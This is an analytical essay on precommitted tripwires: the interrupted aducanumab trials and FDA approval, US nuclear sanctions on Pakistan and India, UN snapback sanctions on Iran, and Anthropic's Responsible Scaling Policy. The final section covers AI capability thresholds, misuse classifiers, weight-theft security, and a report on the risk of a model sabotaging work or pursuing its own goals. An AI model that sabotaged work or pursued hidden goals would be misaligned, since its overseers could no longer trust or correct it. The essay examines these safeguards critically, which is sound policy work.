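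Its explanations for the failure came after the results. One was that ENGAGE's high-dose group happened to include more patients whose disease progressed unusually fast. Another was that fewer ENGAGE patients had received the full high dose. But the gap was modest. In ENGAGE, 22% got all 14 possible infusions at that dose, compared with 29% in EMERGE. ENGAGE's high-dose group also did slightly worse than its low-dose group, which is odd if the problem was too little of the drug.

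The FDA's reviewers found that ENGAGE patients with more exposure to the high dose did about as well as similar patients in EMERGE. However, the groups in this comparison were not randomly assigned. Patients who could take every infusion may have declined more slowly than those who had to stop because of side effects, even without the drug. Massie argued that the success in EMERGE could be misleading too, because placebo patients there seemed to get worse faster after the dose change.

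Biogen did, however, analyze EMERGE using the main measure and method it had chosen before the stop, rather than searching many measures for a favorable one. It used only data collected while patients and raters did not know who was getting the drug, and left out everything recorded after it announced the stop. On November 4, 2019, Biogen added to the statistical plan with the FDA's agreement. The FDA notes that Biogen had not yet finalized the database, but the company had announced the results two weeks earlier, which makes the timing less reassuring. Emerson asks whether a sponsor might benefit from stopping a promising trial early, while it still looks good, but offers no evidence that Biogen did this on purpose.

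The bad futility rule explains why the trials should not have stopped when they did, but not why the FDA approved the drug. The sensible way to correct a mistaken stop was to get the missing evidence. Biogen and the FDA instead treated the interrupted trials as nearly good enough.

### What a plan for reopening would have needed

The monitoring committee could have avoided much of the trouble by checking the forecast before acting on it. It could have looked at each trial separately and asked for the 12 weeks of newer data. Continuing the trials would have carried some risk to patients, since brain scans showed swelling in about 35% of those on the high dose, though most had no symptoms. But the last patients had joined in July 2018, so both trials would have finished around January 2020, and Biogen did not complete its application until July 2020. Letting the trials finish would have given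 a much better answer without delaying the application.

Once Biogen announced the result and stopped the infusions, nobody could restart the same trials. A plan written in 2015 would have had to specify who could reopen the question. In practice, Biogen and the FDA's neuroscience office did so together. The FDA's statisticians took part at first, but were no longer invited to the working group from around October 2019, after raising concerns. Public Citizen's *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen’s BLA for Aducanumab* (2020) complained about this close collaboration. An internal FDA review judged the contacts appropriate, given how badly patients needed a treatment, but found that they "exceeded the norm in some respects".

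The need was real, but officials who have spent a year helping to revive a drug are not well suited to judge it. An outside panel with its own statistician could have decided whether to reopen, much as a separate committee reviewed the estrogen trial. Different FDA staff could then have reviewed any application.

The plan would also have had to specify which data counted. A reasonable rule would include all data collected blind in both trials up to the day of the stop. The analysis would use the original method and adjust for having had two chances to find an effect. Explanations based on dose or fast decline would only be hypotheses to test in the next trial.

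Promising that trial is the hardest part, because people with Alzheimer's decline while they wait. Emerson suggests a design that would reduce the problem. Everyone would take aducanumab at first, and those who tolerated it and seemed to respond would then be randomly assigned to continue or switch to a placebo. If the drug worked, the patients who switched should decline faster.

The FDA did require another trial, but it let Biogen sell the drug first and gave the company until August 2029 to finish. Biogen could therefore meet the condition for release after the release itself. It then had little reason to complete an expensive trial of a drug that hardly anyone was buying, and it ended the trial before establishing whether aducanumab works.

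## US sanctions laws triggered by Pakistani and Indian nuclear weapons

Around 1960, governments discussing a nuclear test ban worried mostly about how to detect violations. Fred Iklé (1961), in *After Detection*, thought detection would not be enough. A country tempted to break an agreement considers its position after the others find out, so even excellent inspection will not deter it if it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

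*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out the rest of the argument. The injured countries have reasons to let a violation pass, because it has already happened and punishing it may endanger other policies that look more promising. Public outrage fades too quickly to help. Iklé expected economic sanctions to be hard to sustain, and to worry cautious governments more than reckless ones. Rearming just enough to restore the old balance doesn't deter cheating either, since a cheat gains if undetected and is no worse off than before if caught. To deter cheating, the injured countries must leave the cheat worse off than before, which means paying for a larger defense and risking a faster arms race. Iklé doubted that they would do so.

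A hypothetical example shows why willingness to respond matters so much. Suppose cheating is worth 10 to a country, and inspectors catch nine cheats in ten. If other countries always respond to detected cheating by cancelling the gain and adding a penalty, a penalty of just over 1 makes cheating a loss on average. If the country expects a response only one time in four, the penalty has to be above 34. Perfect inspection would lower that only to 30, but with the original inspections, a response half the time would lower it to about 12.

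The US Congress tried to settle its response to nuclear proliferation in advance by passing laws that required sanctions. Two of these laws, the Pressler Amendment and the Glenn Amendment, failed in different ways.

### Certifying that Pakistan had no bomb

In 1979 President Carter suspended aid to Pakistan under a law called the Symington Amendment, which required him to do so because Pakistan was building a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States began sending weapons to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. The Reagan administration worked with Congress to give Pakistan a five-year waiver, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013).

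In 1982 Reagan warned Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that aid would end if Pakistan assembled or tested a bomb. Declassified papers collected in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) show officials trying to add a 5% limit on uranium enrichment, enough for a power reactor but far too little for a weapon. They disagreed about what to threaten if Pakistan exceeded it. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted Reagan to say plainly that aid would stop. In his letter of September 1984, Reagan wrote only that going above 5% would have "the same implications" for the relationship as the other forbidden steps. Zia's reply did not mention the limit. In March 1985 the administration notified Congress that it would supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

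The Pressler Amendment, which Congress passed in August 1985, barred most economic and military aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* calls the first finding factual and the second a matter of judgment, and argues that the wording, revised from an earlier proposal by Senators Cranston and Glenn, favored continued aid. The surrounding statute, *22 USC 2375*, provides security assistance to help Pakistan face "the Soviet presence in Afghanistan", so the president had to judge whether to cut off aid to a country that Congress also wanted to arm.

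The law's default was well chosen. Aid would end unless the president signed a statement of fact every year, so he could not avoid the tripwire by keeping quiet, as a reluctant official usually can. (Negotiators later combined a similar default with a reversed veto for UN sanctions on Iran.) The weakness was that a president who refused to sign risked losing Pakistan's help in the war.

Reagan signed on October 27, 1986. A newspaper report from the following week, *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, cited intelligence that Pakistan had enriched uranium to 93.5%; a bomb normally needs about 90%. Pakistan had detonated a high explosive device in September as part of its work on a bomb, the second such test that year. One official said Pakistan could assemble a bomb within two weeks, and another source said it was "two screwdriver turns" from having one.

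The certification could still be literally true if a country possesses a bomb only once someone has assembled it. On that reading, Pakistan could do everything short of assembly without making the certification false. Assembly would also take place indoors, where American officials might never see it.

By 1987 American officials were confronting Zia directly. In August, Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told him the United States had information about enrichment above 90% at Kahuta. Zia laughed this off and said the United States would "have to accept my word." A few weeks earlier, American agents had arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy beryllium for nuclear weapons and a special steel for enrichment centrifuges. The arrest raised the question of whether another law applied, the Solarz Amendment, which cut off aid to countries that tried to smuggle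 bomb-making materials out of the United States.

Officials then argued over how much evidence the law required. The State and Justice Departments wanted the president to have as much discretion as possible, including over whether to wait for the criminal trial. Representative Stephen Solarz, the law's sponsor, said Congress expected the president to act once the evidence made a violation more likely than not. Adelman thought State's lawyers might "lawyer their way around" the law.

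In November Adelman urged Reagan to delay the yearly certification to press Pakistan to stop enriching uranium. Reagan certified on December 17, the same day a jury convicted Pervez, and told Congress that aid was the most effective way to dissuade Pakistan from acquiring a bomb. In January 1988 the White House invoked the Solarz Amendment and immediately waived it on national security grounds.

Bush made the last certification on October 5, 1989, in a single sentence (*Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*). Several officials later told interviewers they had known that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the earlier red lines. In October 1990 Bush could no longer certify, so aid stopped, and 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered stayed in the United States.

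The last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989, so Washington now had much less to lose by offending Pakistan. The withdrawal probably doesn't fully explain the aid cutoff, because Bush certified Pakistan once more eight months later. But during the war, the aid had continued even after reports of weapons-grade uranium.

The ban also had gaps. In July 1992 an official told a Senate panel that private companies could still legally sell Pakistan some military equipment, according to *1992 Pakistan Special Weapons News*. Senator Larry Pressler argued against weakening the law "for whatever reason" (Congressional Record, 1995), but Congress narrowed the ban to military aid.

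### Automatic sanctions after the 1998 tests

The Glenn Amendment, which Congress first passed in 1977 and rewrote in 1994, left much less room for interpretation. It applied to any country that detonated a nuclear device, unless it had already done so before 1967. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* (2001), once the president determined that such a country had tested, he had to impose sanctions "forthwith". These ended most aid, arms sales, military financing and government credit. They also barred American banks from lending to the country's government, restricted exports of sensitive technology, and required the United States to oppose loans from lenders such as the World Bank. The rewritten law covered any device, "whether assembled or disassembled", which would have ruled out the screwdriver argument.

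The president could not waive the sanctions, but he could delay them for up to 30 days of a congressional session. A delay would also have given Congress a fast route to authorizing a waiver. Clinton chose not to delay them. India announced tests on May 11 and 13, 1998, and he ordered sanctions on the 13th. Pakistan announced tests on May 28 and 30, and he ordered sanctions on the 30th.

However, the law set no conditions for lifting the sanctions. They would remain until Congress passed another law, whatever India or Pakistan did next. The drafters may have meant this to be strict, but it meant that anyone who wanted relief had to seek it from Congress.

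The first exemption from the sanctions went to farmers. Pakistan was the third-largest foreign buyer of American wheat and planned to hold an auction in mid-July. The drafters had exempted food from the restrictions on aid, bank loans and exports, but not from the ban on government credit, which American sellers needed to compete. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* reports that Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon warned that farmers were "six days away from a disaster," that the Senate skipped the usual committee review and voted 98 to 0 for an exemption, and that the House followed with hardly any mention of nuclear weapons. The exemption became law on July 14, a day before bidding closed on 365,000 tonnes of wheat, and American farmers won the contract.

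This exemption was reasonable on its own. The law already exempted food in three other places, so a drafter who noticed the gap in a year without a crisis would probably have closed it. But Congress then gave the president power to lift sanctions that the law's drafters had plainly intended.

| Date | Measure | Sanctions affected |
|---|---|---|
| July 14, 1998 | Agriculture Export Relief Act | Exempted farm credits until September 30, 1999, and medicine and fertilizer permanently |
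| October 21, 1998 | India-Pakistan Relief Act | Let the president waive most economic sanctions for a year |
| October 25, 1999 | Defense appropriations act | Let the president waive all nuclear sanctions on both countries indefinitely, including the Pressler Amendment |
| September 22, 2001 | Waiver by President George W. Bush | Lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions, including those on arms exports and military financing |

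Senator John Glenn, who had written the original amendment, kept a broader waiver out of the wheat bill by threatening to filibuster. The Senate approved one days later, while he was away training for a space shuttle flight. In October 1999 both houses passed the indefinite version of the waiver within two days of a military coup in Pakistan. Although Pakistan had tested six nuclear bombs since 1990, American nuclear sanctions now restricted it less than at any time in that period.

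Administration officials also loosened the sanctions in how they interpreted them. The law required the United States to oppose International Monetary Fund loans to Pakistan. In July 1998 officials said they would let loan negotiations proceed and would abstain when the board voted, which they counted as compliance.

The sanctions were light from the start, at least for India. India was due to receive $54.3 million in American development aid that year, but $36.3 million of it was exempt, as was about $92 million a year in food aid. According to the Arms Control Association, India lost $12 million in direct aid, $9 million in housing loan guarantees and $4 to $5 million left over from earlier years. Delays to World Bank loans may have hurt more, because the other large industrial democracies and Russia agreed to postpone loans that did not meet basic needs. India could still absorb sanctions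 on this scale, the kind of outcome Iklé had warned about.

### Why both laws gave way

The two reversals happened at different stages. While the Afghan war lasted, no president declared that the Pressler tripwire had fired, because the threshold was vague and presidents needed Pakistan's help. The Glenn Amendment avoided that problem because its trigger was a nuclear explosion, which the testing country itself announced. Pressure then shifted to the terms for lifting sanctions.

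An independent certifier might have helped in the 1980s. Intelligence agencies already had most of the facts, and an agency with no responsibility for the war could have decided whether to sign the certification. A certifier would have made no difference in 1998, when nobody disputed the tests. The tripwire then needed protection from Congress, which could undo it by ordinary vote, as it could with Medicare's payment formula. Members who voted for relief could also point to benefits for their constituents. Farm and business groups were "key" to the July exemption, according to the Arms Control Association, and by mid-1999 more than a quarter of the House belonged to a caucus devoted to better relations with India.

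There was also a less self-interested argument for relief. Senator Richard Lugar pointed out that the threat of sanctions had stopped neither country from testing, and feared that the sanctions would destabilize Pakistan, which now had nuclear weapons. Kydland and Prescott described this problem, in which a threat loses much of its purpose once it has failed. The sanctions could still serve as a lesson to other countries that might test, but neither those countries nor the people their bombs might later endanger had representatives in Congress.

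### What flexibility bought

Defenders of flexibility say it won cooperation that rigid sanctions would have lost, and they have a good case on Afghanistan. CIA analysts predicted in 1985 that if Washington cut aid, Zia would reduce support for the resistance and speed up work on nuclear weapons, and might even lose power. Washington continued the aid, Pakistan kept the supply route open, and the Soviet army left Afghanistan.

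Flexibility did much less to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which was the law's purpose. Pakistan developed its nuclear capability while receiving about $600 million a year in American aid (Congressional Research Service, 2005). Reagan had argued that the aid itself was a restraint, and Pakistan did not test a bomb while it lasted. But fear of losing aid was probably not the reason, because Pakistan also held off for more than seven years after the cut-off and tested only after India did. Sanctions did no better, since Pakistan kept its program under them. American pressure may have slowed both countries, as the Arms Control Association allows, but it did not stop them.

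Clinton announced the first sanctions waivers in November 1998, citing commitments about further nuclear tests that India and Pakistan had made in return. The State Department preferred the 1999 law to an earlier draft that would have suspended the sanctions for five years, because the law let the president withhold waivers during negotiations. But a waiver is useful in bargaining only if the other side thinks it might not get one. In 1999 India published plans to put nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and Pakistan backed an incursion into Indian-held territory at Kargil. Neither event delayed the law, and Congress did not insist that either country sign the treaty banning nuclear tests.

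After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and Bush lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions eleven days later. The attacks were not the only reason, because his administration had begun reviewing the sanctions on India in August. One useful safeguard in the 1999 law is that its waivers lapse if the country tests again. A future president would then need new permission to keep waiving the sanctions, so their return would not depend on the president's willingness to reimpose them.

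Washington never properly tried a smaller penalty while Pakistan was still building its first bomb. In July 1987, Representative Jim Leach suggested a partial aid cut, warning that the all-or-nothing Solarz Amendment made a waiver "virtually inevitable." That December, after Reagan had certified, Adelman's acting successor, Norman Wulf, proposed withholding some military equipment, such as radar planes, until Pakistan returned to the 5% limit. This would have put pressure on Zia without ending the alliance, but someone who read Wulf's memo wrote "NO" beside the paragraph.

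## The automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran

The Pressler Amendment stopped aid to Pakistan unless the US president signed a statement every year. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a similar default. If another party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously breaking it, the UN's old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Diplomats call this snapback. Britain, France and Germany (the E3) triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions legally returned a month later. Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned, and have blocked the UN bodies that would monitor them.

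### How the veto works in reverse

Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear program, and the sanctions they imposed came to include an arms embargo and a freeze on Iranian assets abroad. In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit the program in exchange for sanctions relief. The Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and set out how the sanctions could return.

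A party with a complaint first takes it to a joint commission of all the parties, which has 15 days to settle it. Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both then have another 15 days, and the commission has 5 more days to consider the board's opinion. If the complaint is still unresolved, the complaining party can notify the Council.

| Time after notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | A party notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" |
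| Day 10 | If no member has submitted a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, the Council's president must submit one |
| Day 30 | Deadline for the vote |
| Midnight GMT after day 30 | The six old resolutions apply again, unless the Council has voted to keep the sanctions lifted |

The complaining party can stop the sanctions from returning by telling the Council that the parties have resolved the issue. If the sanctions do return, they do not apply retroactively to contracts that companies signed while the sanctions were lifted, as long as the contracts were consistent with the deal.

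A Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. A permanent member can therefore normally protect a friendly country by vetoing sanctions against it. Under snapback, the resolution up for a vote would keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto brings them back. Russia could vote to keep them lifted but could not veto their return. The sanctions also return if seven members abstain, because the resolution can then get at most eight votes.

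The evidence standard also favors whoever wants to fire the tripwire. The complaining party has to believe the breach is significant, but no inspector has to certify it and no other party has to agree. Any of several governments can fire it alone, so one reluctant government cannot block it the way a reluctant president could under the Pressler Amendment. But the resolution does not specify who decides whether a notice is valid.

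### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. In August 2020 it asked the Council to extend UN restrictions on arms sales to Iran, which were about to expire. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it. China and Russia voted against, and the other 11 members abstained, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). Six days later, on August 20, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo delivered a snapback notice.

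The Arms Control Association's *UN Defies United States on Sanctions Snapback* sets out the American argument. Resolution 2231 lets any "participant" in the deal trigger snapback, and it still listed the United States as one. The deal's coordinator, Borrell (2020), answered in *Statement by European Union High Representative Josep Borrell* that the United States had ended its participation by presidential memorandum and had taken no part in the deal's activities since. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members wrote to its president to oppose the American move. The resolution's wording gave the American reading some support, but that reading would have let a country drop all its obligations under the deal and keep the power to end the deal for everyone else.

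The sanctions return if the Council does nothing, so under the rules this opposition should not have mattered. The opponents got around the default by arguing that there was no valid notice and the countdown had therefore never started. Indonesia, which held the Council presidency in August, declined to take further action because members disagreed, and Niger took the same position in September. Secretary-General António Guterres also refused to proceed. In a letter quoted in The Independent's *UN chief*, he said it was not his place to act "as if no such uncertainty exists."

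The United States announced on September 19 that virtually all the sanctions were back, and threatened to penalize countries that ignored them. The UN did nothing to put them into effect. The E3 were trying to save the deal, which gave them their own reason to resist. Their joint statement called the American notice "incapable of having legal effect" (E3, 2020).

### Five years of waiting

The E3 already had grounds for a notice of their own, because by late 2019 Iran had exceeded the deal's limits on its enriched uranium stockpile and enrichment level. The E3 opened the dispute process on January 14, 2020, but by February 4 the parties had extended it indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. The process was meant to take 35 days but was still open five and a half years later.

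| | Limit in the deal | September 2020 | November 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | 202.8 kg | 2,105 kg | Exceeded the limit by nearly 50 times |
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 4.5% | 60% |

The right-hand column comes from inspectors' findings in the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). According to the Arms Control Association, by September 2020 Iran would have needed three or four months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, down from 12. As Iklé had predicted, detection was never the problem.

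Snapback was hard to use because it was drastic. It restored all the old sanctions at once, with no option to bring back just one for a small breach. The resolution also records Iran's warning that it would treat the return of any sanctions as grounds to stop complying. And snapback could be used only once, because afterwards there would be no relief left to withdraw. Iran could therefore raise its enrichment in steps, and the E3 had to decide each time whether that step justified using snapback.

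The mechanism's design made delay the natural choice for the E3, though it doesn't explain the whole delay, because they also hoped for a negotiated settlement. Suppose they valued the return of sanctions at 4 and the continuing threat of it at 6. They would keep waiting as long as those values held, however far Iran exceeded the limits. If the threat were about to expire, waiting would be worth nothing and they would trigger the return of sanctions.

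Resolution 2231 was due to expire on October 18, 2025. Sanctions would return 30 days after notice, so the E3 had to give notice by about mid-September. Russia would also take over the Council presidency in October and might have refused to process a notice, as Indonesia had done.

The deadline finally made the E3 decide, but it also tied the timing of their decision to a fixed date rather than to the level of danger. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and inspectors no longer knew what had happened to the uranium. Sanctions would have had a better chance of limiting the stockpile while it was smaller and inspectors could still measure it. But restoring sanctions earlier might also have cut off the E3's access to those inspections sooner.

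### The firing in 2025

On June 12, 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its obligations (UN Geneva, 2025). The finding, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerned undeclared nuclear material at several sites in Iran, which fell under a separate inspection agreement. The finding was not required for snapback, but it made the E3's case easier to defend.

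War broke out between Israel and Iran the next day, and American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear facilities on June 21. The fighting interrupted talks between Washington and Tehran. In August the E3 warned that they would trigger snapback unless Iran reached a diplomatic solution by the end of the month or accepted an extension of the deadline, according to Toumadje (2025), in *E3 Prepared to Trigger Snapback by End of August*.

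They gave notice on August 28. In their letter (E3, 2025), each government wrote that it was "acting individually" as a party to the deal, so Iran presumably could not have stopped the process by winning over only one of them. The same day, Russia and China proposed extending the deal and the resolution by six months, to April 18, 2026 (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2025).

As the procedure required, South Korea, the Council's president, submitted a draft to keep the sanctions lifted. On September 19 it received four votes in favor and nine against, with two abstentions. The Russian and Chinese extension failed by the same margin on September 26, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on September 28, which was still the evening of September 27 in New York.

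Neither draft came near the nine votes it needed, so no veto was needed to defeat either one. The reversed default still decided the outcome. If the E3 had needed a new resolution to impose sanctions, the nine members who rejected relief might have been just enough to pass it, but Russia or China would have vetoed it.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave notice | The United States, which had left the deal | Britain, France and Germany, which had not |
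| Views in the Council | 13 of 15 members opposed the notice | 4 of 15 members voted to keep sanctions lifted |
| Council president | Declined to act | Submitted the draft for a vote |
| UN Secretariat | Took no steps, citing uncertainty | Told member states that the sanctions applied again |

The default worked in 2025 because the officials who had to carry it out accepted the notice. If South Korea and the Secretariat had followed the 2020 precedent, the E3 would have announced sanctions that the UN did not recognize.

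### Is the return valid?

Russia, China and Iran call the E3's notice "null and void". Iran and Russia argue that the E3 had broken their own commitments under the deal and so could not use its remedies. They also say the dispute process was never properly completed, and Russia adds that the joint commission never agreed to start it. The E3 reply that they started the process in January 2020, as the deal's coordinator confirmed the same day.

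The complaint about the dispute process has some basis. The deal required a notice to describe the party's good-faith efforts to exhaust that process, and the parties had left the process open indefinitely. But the operative part of Resolution 2231 only "encourages" parties to use it. Requiring the commission's agreement would also have let Iran and its partners block the first step, defeating the purpose of reversing the veto. The E3's claim to be parties was much stronger than the American one, since they had never left the deal.

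Russia and China also say that the whole resolution expired on October 18, 2025. But under its terms, the resolution does not expire if the old sanctions have already returned, so the dispute still depends on whether the August notice was valid. The resolution gives no court or referee the authority to settle that question.

### The veto returns

Snapback restored the sanctions "in the same manner as they applied before". It also restored the old monitoring arrangements, which Russia and China could obstruct. A committee of all Council members oversees the sanctions and approves its reports by consensus. A panel of experts investigates violations, but its mandate expires unless the Council renews it.

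The Secretariat put the committee's website and sanctions list back online, but the committee has hardly functioned. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that the dispute kept the Council from agreeing on committee chairs for the year. In April, Russia and China reportedly opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the Secretariat's candidates for the panel.

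The veto still mattered in one of three Council votes in 2026. In March and June the Council voted on whether to hold meetings about the committee, and in September on whether to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Each time, 11 members voted in favor, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The meetings went ahead because members cannot veto procedural decisions, but the panel's renewal failed, as Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reported. Snapback had authorized the panel a year earlier, but it never had any members.

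Resolution 2231 could have protected the panel with another reversed default. It already used one for nuclear exports to Iran, under which a recommendation from the joint commission counted as approved unless the Council rejected it within five working days. A similar rule could have kept the panel in existence until the Council voted to end it, and seated the Secretary-General's nominees unless the committee agreed to reject them. Russia and China might not have accepted such a rule in 2015, and even under it they could have refused to cooperate with the experts. But they would have needed nine votes to abolish the panel, and the votes of 2026 suggest they did not have them.

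### What the sanctions have changed

National governments have to enforce the UN sanctions. The European Union restored its own sanctions within days. The United States had sanctioned Iran heavily since 2018, so the UN measures added less pressure than they would have in 2015. On the day of the September 2026 veto, the United States used its own powers to penalize two more companies, accusing them of helping Iran evade sanctions.

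Countries that reject the sanctions can ignore them with few consequences. According to a VOA editorial, which presents the US government's views, the US ambassador told the Council that Russia had sent Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, in violation of the restored arms embargo. An independent panel would normally have investigated this allegation. Without one, other governments must decide whether to believe the United States, which has been at war with Iran.

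The sanctions did not bring inspectors back either. Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that when the IAEA's board passed another resolution criticizing Iran in November 2025, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Britain's ambassador told the Council in September 2026 that inspectors had had no access to nuclear sites since June 2025 (The National, 2026). Before the bombing, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The IAEA has been unable to verify what happened to that uranium.

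This loss of access began with the attacks of June 2025, so snapback did not cause it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, so it is hard to tell what the sanctions alone would have achieved. On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council over the opposition of China, Russia and Niger, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Snapback had already restored the old sanctions, and any permanent member of the Council could veto new ones.

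Supporters of the sanctions are now looking for ways to monitor the sanctions outside the UN. By October 1, 2026, the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to do this (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). One precedent is the team that a group of governments set up to monitor sanctions on North Korea after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel in 2024. Russia and China could not veto such a team for Iran, but they could easily dismiss its reports if all its members supported the sanctions.

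## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Several governments wrote the snapback rule, and any one of them could trigger it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, wrote its own tripwire, decided for itself whether it had fired, and could rewrite it at any time. In 2023 it promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready for its next models, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. That November it announced that it had met one of the most serious thresholds in its policy, and it kept working. Less than three weeks later it disclosed that it had delayed its next model in a separate decision.

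### Where the promise came from

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, on a kind of company policy built from if-then commitments. Under such a policy, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will delay training or release until certain safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the developer would need filters that users could not easily get around and enough security to keep thieves from copying the model. People could agree on this response even if they disagreed about how soon such a model would arrive.

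Karnofsky has since said that the policies had three aims: to push companies to build safeguards faster, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause was not a central aim. In its introduction to the idea, METR even suggested an escape clause for a company whose rivals rushed ahead. The company could continue once it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, but it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

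Anthropic adopted the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. Each set of safeguards made up an AI Safety Level, or ASL (Anthropic, 2026). The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it better understood what such models could do. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

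A footnote in Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was building up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe would probably soon follow, and AI itself could help prevent it. Under the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" protections. If it did so, it would also have to invest heavily in making the case to the US government for regulation. The new condition was much easier to meet than an imminent catastrophe, because a close rival with weaker safeguards is fairly normal in a race between companies a few months apart.

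The second version was also looser in other ways. In its log of revisions, Anthropic admitted to a few small lapses during the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new version lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It had not designed one set of tests to provide the safety margin the policy required, and said that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses had not made its models much less safe. Among other lessons, it concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

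### The threshold that held

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model posed a low risk of seriously helping people make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. Under this evidence standard, as under the default in the Pressler Amendment, doubt was enough to trigger the response.

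This spared Anthropic a long argument, because the facts have stayed unclear. More than nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such trials take so long that developers release more powerful models before the results are available.

The safeguards include classifiers, separate AI programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. The work depended on many teams with other priorities, and a published requirement gave the official in charge of the policy grounds to insist that they do it.

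But Anthropic could meet the requirement and still release its model, so the episode did not test the promise to pause. It is good evidence that a company will take a protective step on uncertain evidence when the cost is reasonable, as Anthropic says it was here.

Anthropic also made ASL-3 easier to meet days before activating it. ASL-3 included a standard for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees working for a foreign government, from the thieves the standard had to stop. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called the revision minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly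 weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it.

The new wording may have been more sensible. Karnofsky later wrote that some people had taken the standard to mean that even skilled employees with authorized access could not steal the weights, which he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others had read it as a much easier standard, which Anthropic probably would have met without some of its most laborious new controls. Still, a company that finds its rule ambiguous should settle the meaning long before it has to comply. It is hard to believe that Anthropic would have amended the footnote that week if no deadline had been near.

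The next threshold concerned AI that does AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic had split it into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Even at the lower level, Anthropic would have to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

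On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower level. It conceded that ruling out that level with confidence was becoming difficult, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised a few months earlier, and removed the threshold two weeks later.

### What version 3.0 changed

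In the new version of February 24, 2026, Anthropic deleted its commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It divided its safeguards into those it would adopt regardless of what other companies did and more ambitious ones it recommended to the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop theft by foreign governments became only a recommendation.

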